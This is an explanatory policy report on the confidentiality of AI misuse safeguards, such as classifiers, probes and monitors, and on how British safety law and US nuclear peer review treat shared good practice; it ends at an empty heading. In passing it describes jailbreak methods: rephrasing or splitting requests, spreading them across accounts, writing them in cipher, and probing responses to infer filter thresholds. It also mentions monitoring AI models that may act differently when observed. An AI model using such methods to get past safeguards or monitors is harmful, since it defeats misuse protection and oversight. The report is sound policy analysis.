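# Confidentiality of AI safeguard techniques and the sharing of good practice among developers

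## Why safeguard methods stay private and what a shared benchmark needs

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use safeguards to reduce the chance or the harm of misuse, theft or loss of control. A safeguard may be a program that blocks questions about nerve agents, a team that investigates suspicious accounts, or protection for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has it). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring, and evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses is limited.

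Secrecy about safeguards matters because regulators and courts often judge a company partly by what its better competitors already do. If only one company knows how the industry's best misuse filter works, nobody can compare weaker filters with it, so it cannot become a benchmark. Here, "benchmark" means a known standard of protection for judging a developer's safeguards, although elsewhere in AI it means a test of what a model can do.

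### The main kinds of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has described the measures its members use or study. Some limit what the model knows, either by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by trying to make a finished model "unlearn" it. A user can sometimes put the missing knowledge back through the prompt or further training.

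Refusal training changes a model's behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals and on human or AI ratings of its answers. Users get around this training with jailbreaks, prompts that rephrase a forbidden request, break it into steps or hide it in another context.

Detection uses a classifier, often a second language model, that runs alongside the main model and scores the user's request or the model's reply for signs of harm. A probe is a type of classifier that takes less compute and scores the model's internal activations instead of its text. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the developer, the system blocks the reply, ends the session or sends the case to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also stops more harmless ones.

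Access controls limit who can use each version of a model and what the model itself can access. They include identity checks, gradual release to larger groups of users, and sandboxes that isolate a model from sensitive systems. Protecting model weights from theft is a separate task, closer to ordinary corporate and military security.

### The reasons for secrecy

US trade secret law supports the commercial reason for keeping safeguard methods private. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The definition covers methods, processes and code. A misuse classifier can easily meet both conditions, since one that stops as many dangerous requests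 as a competitor's while annoying fewer honest customers makes for a better product. Publishing the method gives away that advantage at once. A developer that keeps it secret has the advantage only until someone else works it out, because the law does not protect against reverse engineering or independent derivation.

How long that takes depends on the method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, examined the know-how behind AI progress in general. It did not look specifically at safeguards, but the properties it lists seem to apply to them too. Outsiders can infer some techniques, but not others, from a system's behaviour. Some techniques give an advantage for weeks and others for years. A technique that fits into a few sentences can leak through a casual conversation.

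Trade secret law does not require a developer to keep a method from everyone. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, a person who receives a secret under a duty of confidence and discloses it without consent commits misappropriation. A developer can therefore show a method to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and keep its legal protection. It can also show the method to a competitor this way, although doing so raises antitrust questions.

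Developers' critics take security more seriously than any other reason for keeping safeguard methods private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a "transparency-security trade-off" between openness, which enables accountability and collaboration, and concealment, which protects against people who would exploit the knowledge. The trade-off is sharper for some measures than for others. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, separate practices that shape a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch violations. Describing how a developer trains its model to refuse will generally reveal no specific weakness, but describing a particular monitor might. For instance, the Frontier Model Forum notes that an attacker can defeat some classifiers by spreading a request over several accounts. An attacker who knows that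 a developer relies on such a classifier would know to try this first.

Some safeguard material would be dangerous even if no safeguard depended on it. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an "information hazard" as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His typology includes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and attention hazards, where drawing attention to a known fact raises the risk. To test a biological-weapons classifier, a developer needs realistic dangerous questions and some idea of the right answers, so that it can judge the model's replies. This test material would still be dangerous to publish if the developer replaced the classifier. So would a list of the pathogens the classifier watches for most closely, because it would show which pathogens experts worry about most.

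Fear of lawsuits is another reason to keep safeguard methods private. Under US negligence law, a developer may owe damages if it failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn that this could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, because the record might later help a plaintiff. Publication adds a further legal risk because, as a commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights points out, plaintiffs may cite a company's own policies and aspirational statements as the standard of care it failed to meet.

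It is hard to say how much of developers' silence is explained by fear of liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, suspect that this fear gives developers a reason not to answer reports of flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the developer xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. An understaffed safety team would explain the lack of any further reply as well as fear of liability would.

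Embarrassment is the least respectable motive for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to withhold stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell whether results are being withheld for this reason or a justified one. Security alone does not seem to determine how much is kept secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe two Anthropic programmes for reporting jailbreaks. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers even flaws Anthropic has already fixed, while the one for cyberattacks lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the cyber programme followed a government intervention. Information hazards could explain part of the difference, since a chemical recipe stays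 dangerous after the flaw is fixed, but they do not explain secrecy about whether a flaw existed at all.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

This argument is an old one in computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and that its capture by the enemy should cause no trouble. In the modern version, a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The owner can quickly replace a key, which is a short secret value, but a design stays in use for years, many people have to know it, and it can't be made secret again once it leaks.

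Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply that experience to AI. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it gives the system's owner a false sense of safety and prevents the scrutiny that would have exposed its flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly concludes that experience in computer security strongly suggests security through obscurity will not work for AI.

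Kerckhoffs's standard seems to apply only partly to a misuse classifier, because the analogy assumes that a strong public design is available. Cryptographers have ciphers that stay secure even though everyone can study them, but nobody has a classifier like that. A classifier's boundary between harmful and harmless is statistical, and an attacker with a copy can search for dangerous requests that it labels harmless. Hall and colleagues add that disclosing the metric an AI system optimises can make the metric easier to game, which has no good parallel in security. A classifier that would fail on publication is weak by Kerckhoffs's standard, but its developer may have nothing better, and hiding the details may then be sensible for now.

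However, keeping safeguard methods secret provides only limited protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work across a wide variety of harmful requests) in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques, without any leaked design. Publishing safeguard details could still do harm, since better-informed attackers might have succeeded faster or against the other two models as well.

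Outsiders can also scrutinise safeguards that have not been published. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to get requests past the filters by writing them in cipher, and the developers used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A few well-chosen outsiders can provide much of what Hall and colleagues want from openness, but not public confidence.

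Kerckhoffs's principle is most useful here for separating the parts of a safeguard that need secrecy from those that don't. Some parts resemble a key because the developer can change them easily and they are useful mainly to someone trying to get past the safeguard. These include detection thresholds, watch lists of suspicious terms or accounts, and the prompts developers use to test their own filters. The general design, the number and training of human reviewers, and the measured rate at which the safeguard catches dangerous requests are not like a key. An attacker gains little, for example, from knowing that twelve people review flagged conversations around the clock. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) draws almost the same line for system cards, the documents in which developers describe their AI systems. It recommends publishing design, evaluation methods and governance, while sharing red-team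 prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing the defences only through trusted channels.

The comparison with cryptography is inexact in places. An attacker learns nothing from a wrong guess at a good cipher's key, but one who sends a chatbot slightly different requests learns each time whether the filter reacted, and can gradually work out its threshold. The threshold stays secret only if the developer also detects and suspends accounts that probe it. A classifier's weights are as useful to an attacker as a key, but they are harder to replace because the developer must train a new classifier.

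### What a benchmark needs

Under British safety law, a shared standard can determine whether a company has met its legal duty. The law requires companies to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding measures until further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. Regulators recognise certain standards as relevant good practice, meaning that following them satisfies the law for a given kind of risk. Whether an unpublished practice can qualify is a separate legal question. In American cases brought after harm has occurred, van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

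For any of this to work, other people must first know that the practice exists. They must also be able to specify it in enough detail for an engineer elsewhere to build it or an inspector to recognise it, and a phrase like "robust monitoring" is too vague for that. To compare themselves with it, they need a common measure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that this is missing for jailbreaks. Developers grade reported flaws by their own, often unpublished criteria, and a flaw of the highest severity at one company might hardly count at another. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues for common evaluations because clear problem statements and tests have sped up progress in many other parts of machine learning. Finally, someone other than the developer must be able to check the claim.

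### A misuse classifier in four layers

An invented example shows how much of this a developer could reveal, and with what consequences. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them are real attempts to get help with a biological weapon. A classifier gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1, and the system blocks everything that scores 0.80 or more. It catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly blocks 0.2% of the harmless ones. Each day, it therefore stops 950 attempts, misses 50 and blocks about 20,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in twenty blocked conversations is a real attempt. With a threshold of 0.60, the system might stop 980 attempts but block 100,000 harmless conversations.

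Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade what a developer might tell outside evaluators about such a safeguard. A list of measures counts as minimal disclosure. Architecture, performance figures and thresholds count as substantial, and direct access to the classifier and its adversarial prompts as comprehensive. That scale suits a confidential relationship. For publication the middle grade needs splitting up, because performance figures are far less use to an attacker than thresholds are. This leaves four layers of fact (all details again invented):

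| Layer | What the developer would publish | Gain to an attacker | Gain to a rival | Gain to a regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That it exists | A classifier screens every conversation for biological-weapons requests | Almost none, since the first blocked request reveals it | Knowledge that a competitor finds the cost bearable | Grounds for asking other developers why they have none |
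| How it is built | A probe screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a larger classifier, then to twelve reviewers | Hints about where to look for gaps | Most of the commercial value | A specification to hold others to |
| How well it performs | 95% caught, 0.2% false alarms | A rough idea of how many attempts to make, and which developer is weakest | A target to beat | A basis for comparison |
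| Its exact settings | The 0.80 threshold, the watch list, the test prompts | A way to rehearse until a request scores 0.79 | Little from the threshold, more from the prompts | A means of checking the other claims |

Publishing the first layer is easy to justify. The main exception is a covert monitor, including one that watches an AI model that might behave differently if it knew it was being monitored.

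The difficult layer is how the classifier is built, because a benchmark needs this information and there are both commercial and security reasons to keep it private. The security risk of sharing it depends largely on the level of detail. Saying that a lightweight probe runs first, followed by a larger classifier, is useful to engineers and gives attackers little help. Saying that the larger classifier processes only the last 2,000 words would show attackers that they should pad the conversation. A regulator would also want to know about that limit, but doesn't need it to be published.

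Performance figures are only as informative as the test behind them. A classifier that catches 95% of crude requests may be worse than one that catches 80% of requests disguised by experts, and a developer that knows the published measure can tune its classifier to it. Developers therefore need a common test whose prompts stay secret and change from time to time. Fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from sharing performance figures more than other information about their safeguards, because a figure such as "50 missed attempts a day" would be of little use to an attacker but could help a plaintiff's lawyer a great deal.

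Developers can keep the exact settings private with little loss to anyone, provided that someone independent sees them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest controlled environments where evaluators test filters under supervision, with access that expires and a log of everything they do. Without such access, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of the other three layers, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note that a developer could understate its risks if no outside party can check. They cite one recent attempt to address this, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models. METR then released a report on the risks of using such models inside the companies, the first such report to cover more than one developer.

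## Whether unpublished practice counts as good practice in British safety law

Under British safety law, an unpublished practice may count as good practice, but only after a regulator has seen and recognised it. The main regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The Act requires employers to reduce risks to their workers, and to anyone else their work endangers, "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE treats this phrase as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

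No ALARP regime specific to frontier AI is in force. The Act's general duties apply to all employers, including AI developers with staff in Britain, but HSE does not appear to have set out what those duties would require for misuse classifiers or the protection of model weights. Applying the law to developers therefore means arguing by analogy with factories and reactors. Britain has already written ALARP rules for one new industry, spaceflight. Under the UK Government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator*, a licence applicant must show that it has followed recognised good practice, and appropriate standards "where they exist", and has considered further ways to reduce the risk.

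The ALARP test comes from a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board, in which the Court of Appeal treated time and trouble, as well as money, as part of the employer's sacrifice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

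There is no definitive legal guidance on how much disproportion is "gross", but Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives some rough figures. Its *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, issued in October 2025, cites a former head of HSE, who suggested that costs could reach up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, about twice for low risks to the public and around ten times for higher ones. Suppose an extra layer of screening would cost a developer £6 million a year and avert harm worth £1 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test and would not be required under a factor of two, but under a factor of ten the developer would have to install it.

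### What HSE counts as good practice

Inspectors rarely need that calculation, because they can usually compare a company's precautions with good practice. In HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a standard counts as good practice only if HSE has "judged and recognised" it as satisfying the law when applied appropriately to a relevant case. So a precaution can be effective, and even common, without being good practice in this sense. HSE also distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum.

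Approved Codes of Practice come first in HSE's list of sources of good practice. If prosecutors prove that a company did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find it at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE's own guidance comes next. HSE may also recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from national and international standards bodies, and guidance agreed by a trade federation or professional institution that represents a sector. Finally, it may recognise unwritten practice that is well defined and established and that a sector has adopted as its standard. ONR ranks the sources in much the same order, according to the weight each would probably carry in court, and also puts unwritten practice last.

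A practice can be unwritten without being secret. Scaffolders, for example, may have a habit that appears in no manual but that any of them could describe to an inspector. The developer of a confidential AI safeguard has probably documented it in detail, but few outsiders have read the document. HSE's guidance does not address this case directly, so whether such a safeguard counts as good practice depends on the conditions that a practice must meet before HSE will recognise it.

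Paragraph 3.9 of HSE's 2003 guidance lists the conditions for good practice. The practice must take account of the risks, the costs and benefits, the feasibility of the measures and the level of control they achieve. It should favour eliminating a hazard, or controlling it at source through engineering, over procedures and protective equipment. For AI, this would probably mean filtering dangerous material out of the training data in preference to relying on staff to review suspicious conversations. The practice must also have a clearly defined scope, and it must be possible to specify it clearly, either because it is written down or because it is well defined and established in a sector.

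None of these conditions requires publication. On a literal reading, a confidential engineering manual would count as a clear specification as long as HSE could read it, but a vague public promise would not. It is harder to show how much control a secret method achieves, because HSE would need performance figures and some way to check them.

HSE's procedure for recognising good practice is a bigger obstacle to unpublished methods than its conditions. HSE says it decides what good practice is by consensus, after discussion with employers, trade associations, trade unions, other government departments, safety professionals and suppliers. These groups would probably struggle to agree on a method that most of them were not allowed to see. HSE also warns its staff not to assume that a high standard is ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) just because a few employers have adopted it. Inspectors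 should not try to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it, and a company that set itself the higher standard may relax to the accepted one.

### What recognition changes

Once HSE recognises a practice, it expects companies to apply it as a minimum. New installations should meet current good practice, and existing ones should meet it as far as the law requires. A company may control the risk differently if it can show that the remaining risk is no greater. According to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), this minimum applies regardless of specific risk estimates. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could not drop a recognised safeguard merely because its own tests suggested that its model gave attackers little help.

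Recognition also helps the companies that comply, since following good practice may be enough to show that a risk is ALARP. However, HSE warns that it may not be enough for high hazards, which could harm many people in a single event, when the good practice does not fully cover the circumstances. The company must then ask what else would reduce the risk, and HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that an accident is unlikely. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would seem to be a high hazard.

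According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), relevant good practice is a policy concept that regulators use, with no basis in legislation. A regulator's view of it is likely to persuade a court, but the court makes the final decision. ONR considers the concept less helpful in novel circumstances, where it is usually only a starting point. The standard is the same whatever a company's size or ability to pay, so under a similar regime a small developer could not use lack of money as a defence. ONR also applies the concept to security duties, which would bring the theft of model weights closer to its scope than a guide about industrial accidents might suggest.

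A new technology may have no relevant good practice. HSE then expects a company to work from "first principles" and adopt any further measure unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. A private method can matter here even if HSE has not recognised it as good practice, because one developer's experience with it is evidence of its feasibility and cost. Such evidence only helps HSE argue about one company at a time, whereas recognition would let it hold the whole industry to the method.

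### What the courts expect an employer to know

A civil court considers whether a particular employer took reasonable care, given what it knew or ought to have known. The standard test comes from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), which Lord Mance quotes in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). An employer may follow a recognised and general practice that has gone on for a substantial period without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date. An employer that knows more than average about the risks may have to take more than the average precautions.

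In a 1984 case about noise in ship repair, Mr Justice Mustill said that industry practice influences the standard of care but does not determine it. An employer cannot excuse itself simply by proving that its competitors were just as negligent. But he thought courts should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow".

Baker shows how these principles work when some employers know more than others. Mrs Baker worked for 18 years in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, where she was probably exposed to noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. A 1972 government code of practice set the limit at 90 decibels but warned that this would not remove all risk. Each extra 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so the gap between 85 and 90 is larger than it looks. The trial judge heard her claim for hearing loss and six others against four companies. He held that an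 average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s and was not liable before January 1990, so Mrs Baker lost.

The judge held two of the companies potentially liable from 1985, five years before their less attentive competitors. He found that both understood the danger by the start of 1983, and he allowed them two years to act. Courtaulds, the parent of one, had set up a noise committee, and in 1983 its legal department and medical officer strongly recommended ear protectors for anyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. At the other, Pretty Polly, an internal memorandum of December 1982 put the risk of hearing damage at 10% after 40 years at 85 decibels. The judge conceded that it was "not attractive" for companies with safety departments to be worse off than ignorant ones, but thought this followed from a test based on what each employer understood.

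The Court of Appeal moved the dates earlier, and the Supreme Court restored the judge's decision by three to two. The judges in the majority disagreed about Courtaulds and Pretty Polly. Lord Mance thought that neither company had learned anything new, and that both had merely formed a different opinion from published information about which precautions to take. He wrote that extra liability would be appropriate if a company's resources or diligence had produced fresh knowledge. Lord Dyson thought it was enough that the companies had concluded the official limit was no longer acceptable. Lord Mance had no majority for his view, so the 1985 date stood. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the two dissenting judges would have held employers liable from the late 1970s.

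A developer's private test results seem to make a stronger case for extra liability than anything Courtaulds knew. The figures in Pretty Polly's memorandum came from an international standard published in 1975, whereas a developer that measures how often attackers get past its filter, and how much a second classifier helps, has facts that nobody else has. Lord Mance and Lord Dyson would probably both regard that as greater than average knowledge. Keeping the results confidential would not necessarily keep them out of court, since the internal documents of both Courtaulds and Pretty Polly became evidence in Baker.

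Being vaguely aware that others are worried about a risk does not give an employer more than average knowledge of it. A manager at Quantum, which had taken on the liabilities of Mrs Baker's employer, knew in 1982 that the European Commission had proposed a lower noise limit. In 1983 an insurer's survey of one factory recommended ear protection in areas above 87 decibels. The trial judge still found that Quantum had only average knowledge, and the UK Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal should not have interfered with that finding.

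Following an official code is not a complete defence. Lord Dyson wrote that it would often defeat a negligence claim, but might not if heavy lobbying had lowered the code's standards or if the code had failed to keep up with technology. Both would be reasonable worries about a safeguard code written by AI developers. Lord Mance also cast some doubt on the ALARP calculation. He called requiring a "substantial disproportion" between cost and risk an unjustified addition to the words of the statute, though this remark was not needed to decide the case. HSE and ONR still apply the gross disproportion test from Edwards.

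The Law Society of Scotland's *Making safety work* explains that in October 2013 the law stopped allowing civil claims for breach of work-related regulations. Negligence has since become more important to injured workers. The article discusses Kennedy v Cordia (2016), the case of a carer who had to visit clients at home in hazardous weather. The Scottish appeal court had relied on a 1909 rule that an employer is at fault for omitting a precaution only if others commonly take it, or if it is so obviously needed that omitting it would be folly. Under that rule, an employer could hardly ever be at fault for omitting a precaution that others kept secret.

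The Supreme Court allowed the carer's appeal. In a passage that Ampersand Advocates (2016) quotes, it held that the duty is no longer confined to common or obvious precautions, and that an employer can be negligent by failing to seek out knowledge of risks that are not obvious. According to the court's summary, a reasonably prudent employer would carry out a risk assessment to choose suitable precautions. Employers therefore have a weaker defence than they used to when they argue that nobody else takes a particular precaution.

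All these claims came from employees. Someone injured by a criminal who had used a chatbot would first have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, and English courts are generally reluctant to hold one person or company responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing.

### Three ways of holding a method

Suppose that a developer screens conversations with a cheap probe and passes doubtful cases to a larger classifier, as in the earlier example. HSE could enforce this method against a developer as recognised good practice. Failing that, a regulator or court could hold the developer at fault because of what it knew. No court has considered such a case, but the guidance and the judgments suggest these answers:

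| Who holds the method | A developer that uses it | A developer that knows of it | A developer that does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer, in secret | Not as good practice, but dropping it would be hard to justify | Possibly, if it knows enough to build a version lawfully | No |
| Several developers, in confidence | Yes if HSE recognises it; otherwise through its own knowledge | Probably, if it has received the details | Not until a regulator tells it |
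| A trade body, which publishes it without the settings | Yes, once HSE recognises it | Yes, once HSE recognises it | Yes, because it ought to know |

HSE's warning about the high standards of a few employers applies even more strongly to a secret method used by only one. In other industries, the developer could drop to the accepted standard, but frontier AI doesn't have one. The developer would have to show from first principles that the cost of keeping the classifier was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, which is difficult to argue when it is already paying that cost. If it removed the classifier and someone came to harm, its own measurements would be evidence against it.

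A competitor that has only heard rumours about the classifier is in much the same position as Quantum. One that has hired an engineer who can explain the design knows far more, but may not be able to use the information lawfully. The cost of a licence, or of developing its own version, would then count as part of the sacrifice. A competitor that knows nothing about the method is not at fault for failing to copy it, but after Kennedy it might be at fault for never investigating the risk that the method controls.

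Developers could share a method in confidence, and the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is the obvious candidate for such an arrangement. HSE would have to decide whether the companies involved amounted to a sector or only to the "few employers" its warning mentions. Frontier AI is such a small industry that they could be both. If most frontier developers used the method and HSE had read a full specification, HSE could probably defend recognising it as good practice, at least for the companies that also had the specification.

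A company that received the details and did nothing would be the most exposed to liability, because it would know about the risk and a workable remedy, and that competitors had found the cost bearable. A developer outside the group could not be expected to follow a specification it had no right to see. A cautious lawyer would therefore have a reason to advise against joining the group or opening the documents, which is the same unattractive result that troubled the judge in Baker.

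HSE already lists guidance from sector bodies as a possible source of good practice, but a method published without its settings may not be specific enough. A developer could install a nearly useless classifier and say that it had complied. One possible solution is to specify a result, as the 1972 noise code did. It set a limit of 90 decibels, which anyone with the right meter could check, however an employer quietened its machines. A safeguard code could similarly require a classifier to catch 95% of dangerous requests on a common confidential test, without stating the classifier's threshold.

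Publication also makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance of good practice. Guy Warwick, a company in the Baker litigation, had fewer than 400 employees, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the 1972 code. The UK Supreme Court still applied the same January 1990 date to it as to Quantum. Trade body guidance would not bind anyone automatically, though, because HSE can decline to recognise it and a developer can use another equally effective method.

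### Fair notice and confidential inspection

The main argument against counting private practice is that a company cannot follow a standard it is not allowed to read. The objection is more serious because breaching the 1974 Act's general duties is a crime. Lord Mance made a similar point about the older Factories Act in Baker, where he found nothing to suggest that Parliament had meant to separate criminal liability from "the ordinary understanding of reasonable employers".

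Outsiders also cannot check private practice, and Hall and colleagues object to secrecy in security for the same reason. A secret standard may suit the largest developers because smaller ones would struggle to afford it. If HSE recognised such a standard after hearing only from the companies that use it, nobody else would have had a chance to object.

Defenders of private practice can reply that a regulator can inspect it in confidence. Section 27 of the 1974 Act allows HSE, with the Secretary of State's consent, to require anyone to provide information that it needs for its work. Inspectors have separate powers to enter premises. Section 28 generally forbids anyone to disclose information provided under section 27 without the provider's consent. Section 28(7), which specifically mentions trade secrets, allows inspectors to disclose what they learn through their own powers only for the purposes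 of their functions, for legal proceedings and official inquiries, or with consent. HSE's *Information which may be disclosed* warns inspectors that any other release that identifies a person or place is a crime, for which they could go to prison.

Later amendments to section 28 weaken this protection. The restrictions do not apply to a public authority under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 that holds the information on its own behalf. Taken literally, this seems to remove much of the ban on disclosure for HSE, although HSE's guidance describes the amendments mainly as a route for disclosure under that Act. On the literal reading, a developer would have to rely on the exemptions in freedom of information law, which cover trade secrets and information received in confidence. The trade secrets exemption does not protect the information if the public interest in disclosure is stronger.

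Section 28 also allows some disclosures that a developer afraid of lawsuits would dislike. An inspector may give a likely party to a civil case a written statement of relevant facts that the inspector observed. Inspectors must also tell employees certain facts when necessary to keep them adequately informed about their own safety. Section 28(7) does not apply to ONR's inspectors, so developers could not assume that it would cover a future AI regulator.

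Confidential inspection is a reasonable answer to the lack of an outside check if the inspectors understand the safeguards they are examining. It does not by itself give other companies notice. But section 28 also lets HSE disclose information in a form that cannot be linked to a particular person or case. HSE could therefore examine several developers' classifiers and publish guidance on the level of protection they achieve, without naming the companies or revealing their thresholds. Because there are so few frontier developers, competitors might still guess where a distinctive technique came from, so the guidance would have to stay fairly general.

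An inspector can also use their knowledge of a private method without describing it to anyone. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a guide to major hazards that HSE has since withdrawn, told inspectors to accept a risk as ALARP if neither they nor the operator could identify further measures that looked reasonable. An inspector who has seen a better classifier at one developer can ask about more measures at the next. That developer would learn that regulators think stronger protection is feasible, and would have time to find its own way of achieving it before any enforcement.

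## Confidential peer review in the US nuclear industry

American nuclear power companies have shared lessons in confidence since 1979, much as British inspectors can carry lessons from one company to the next. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit in Atlanta, sends teams to inspect every commercial nuclear plant in the country, and some of the inspectors work for other power companies. INPO has no legal powers and does not publish its reports. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), separately checks that plants obey the law.

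### Why the companies founded INPO

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time. The operators at Three Mile Island had received no clear warning about the problem.

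A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the commission wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The companies had begun to organise within days of the accident, according to the EPRI Journal (1980), the magazine of their research institute. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant has belonged to INPO since the institute began. INPO describes its present work in a chapter of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the regulator published in May 2026.

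In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why independent companies would submit to each other's inspections. The public and politicians did not distinguish much between nuclear plants, so an accident at the worst-run plant could bring new rules, or even closure, for all the others. A careful company therefore had a large financial stake in how careless ones ran their plants, but it could not enter those plants until INPO arranged for companies to inspect each other.

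The US nuclear industry of the 1980s was well suited to confidential peer review. Many of its managers had served in the nuclear navy, including INPO's first president, Dennis Wilkinson, who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Most power companies also had regional monopolies, so they could help each other maintain equipment without losing customers. Frontier AI developers probably have as much reason to fear each other's accidents, but they sell similar products to the same people. Helping a competitor build a better misuse classifier therefore has a commercial cost that INPO's founders mostly did not face. Some American power companies now compete, but INPO reports that they still value sharing safety lessons.

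### How an evaluation works

INPO bases its evaluations on written performance objectives, which it drafts with its members and now issues jointly with its international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The objectives cover 15 areas of a plant's work and are deliberately stricter than the law. Each objective describes a result, and the plant chooses how to achieve it. For example, one objective from 1981 was to protect workers and equipment through effective "tagout", which means labelling switches and valves that nobody should touch during repairs.

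INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Full reviews, with 18 to 25 people, alternate with smaller visits that start with a team of four and grow if the plant's performance raises concern. The team studies the plant's data beforehand and watches some of the work at busy times, such as refuelling shutdowns. It also puts the operating crews through simulated emergencies. INPO expected its members to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. While looking for faults at another company's plant, these visitors also see how people there do the same jobs.

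The team presents its findings and a rating to the company's chief executive at a private exit meeting. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the ratings to a 1983 workshop for chief executives, where INPO gave each of them an overall assessment of their plants. The assessment later became a number from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant where "the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced". By 2007, no plant had received a 5 for more than ten years. The company responds to each criticism in writing with the actions it will take, and the next team checks whether it has taken them.

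INPO keeps the details of each plant's evaluation private, even from other members, but it shares the ratings with the members' chief executives. Rees describes an annual conference at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives, who controlled their companies' budgets, how every plant had scored, by name. The heads of the best plants could enjoy the recognition, while those of the worst sat among peers who knew that an accident at one of those plants could harm their own companies.

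A poor evaluation can also raise a member's insurance premiums. Members that buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, have told INPO to let the insurer read their reports. According to GAO, the insurer has good reason to care how well staff maintain the equipment because it covers damage to the plant and part of the cost of replacement electricity while the plant is shut. In 1991, the companies that insured plants against claims from the public did not receive the reports.

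If a company ignores INPO's criticism, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. INPO can also monitor a weak plant more closely and require a recovery plan. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership. INPO had never done this by 2007, but it warned that suspension would make it harder for a company to get insurance and therefore to keep its plants running. Industries that later imitated INPO, such as offshore drilling, have mostly had weaker sanctions.

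### The 1981 report on the Cooper plant

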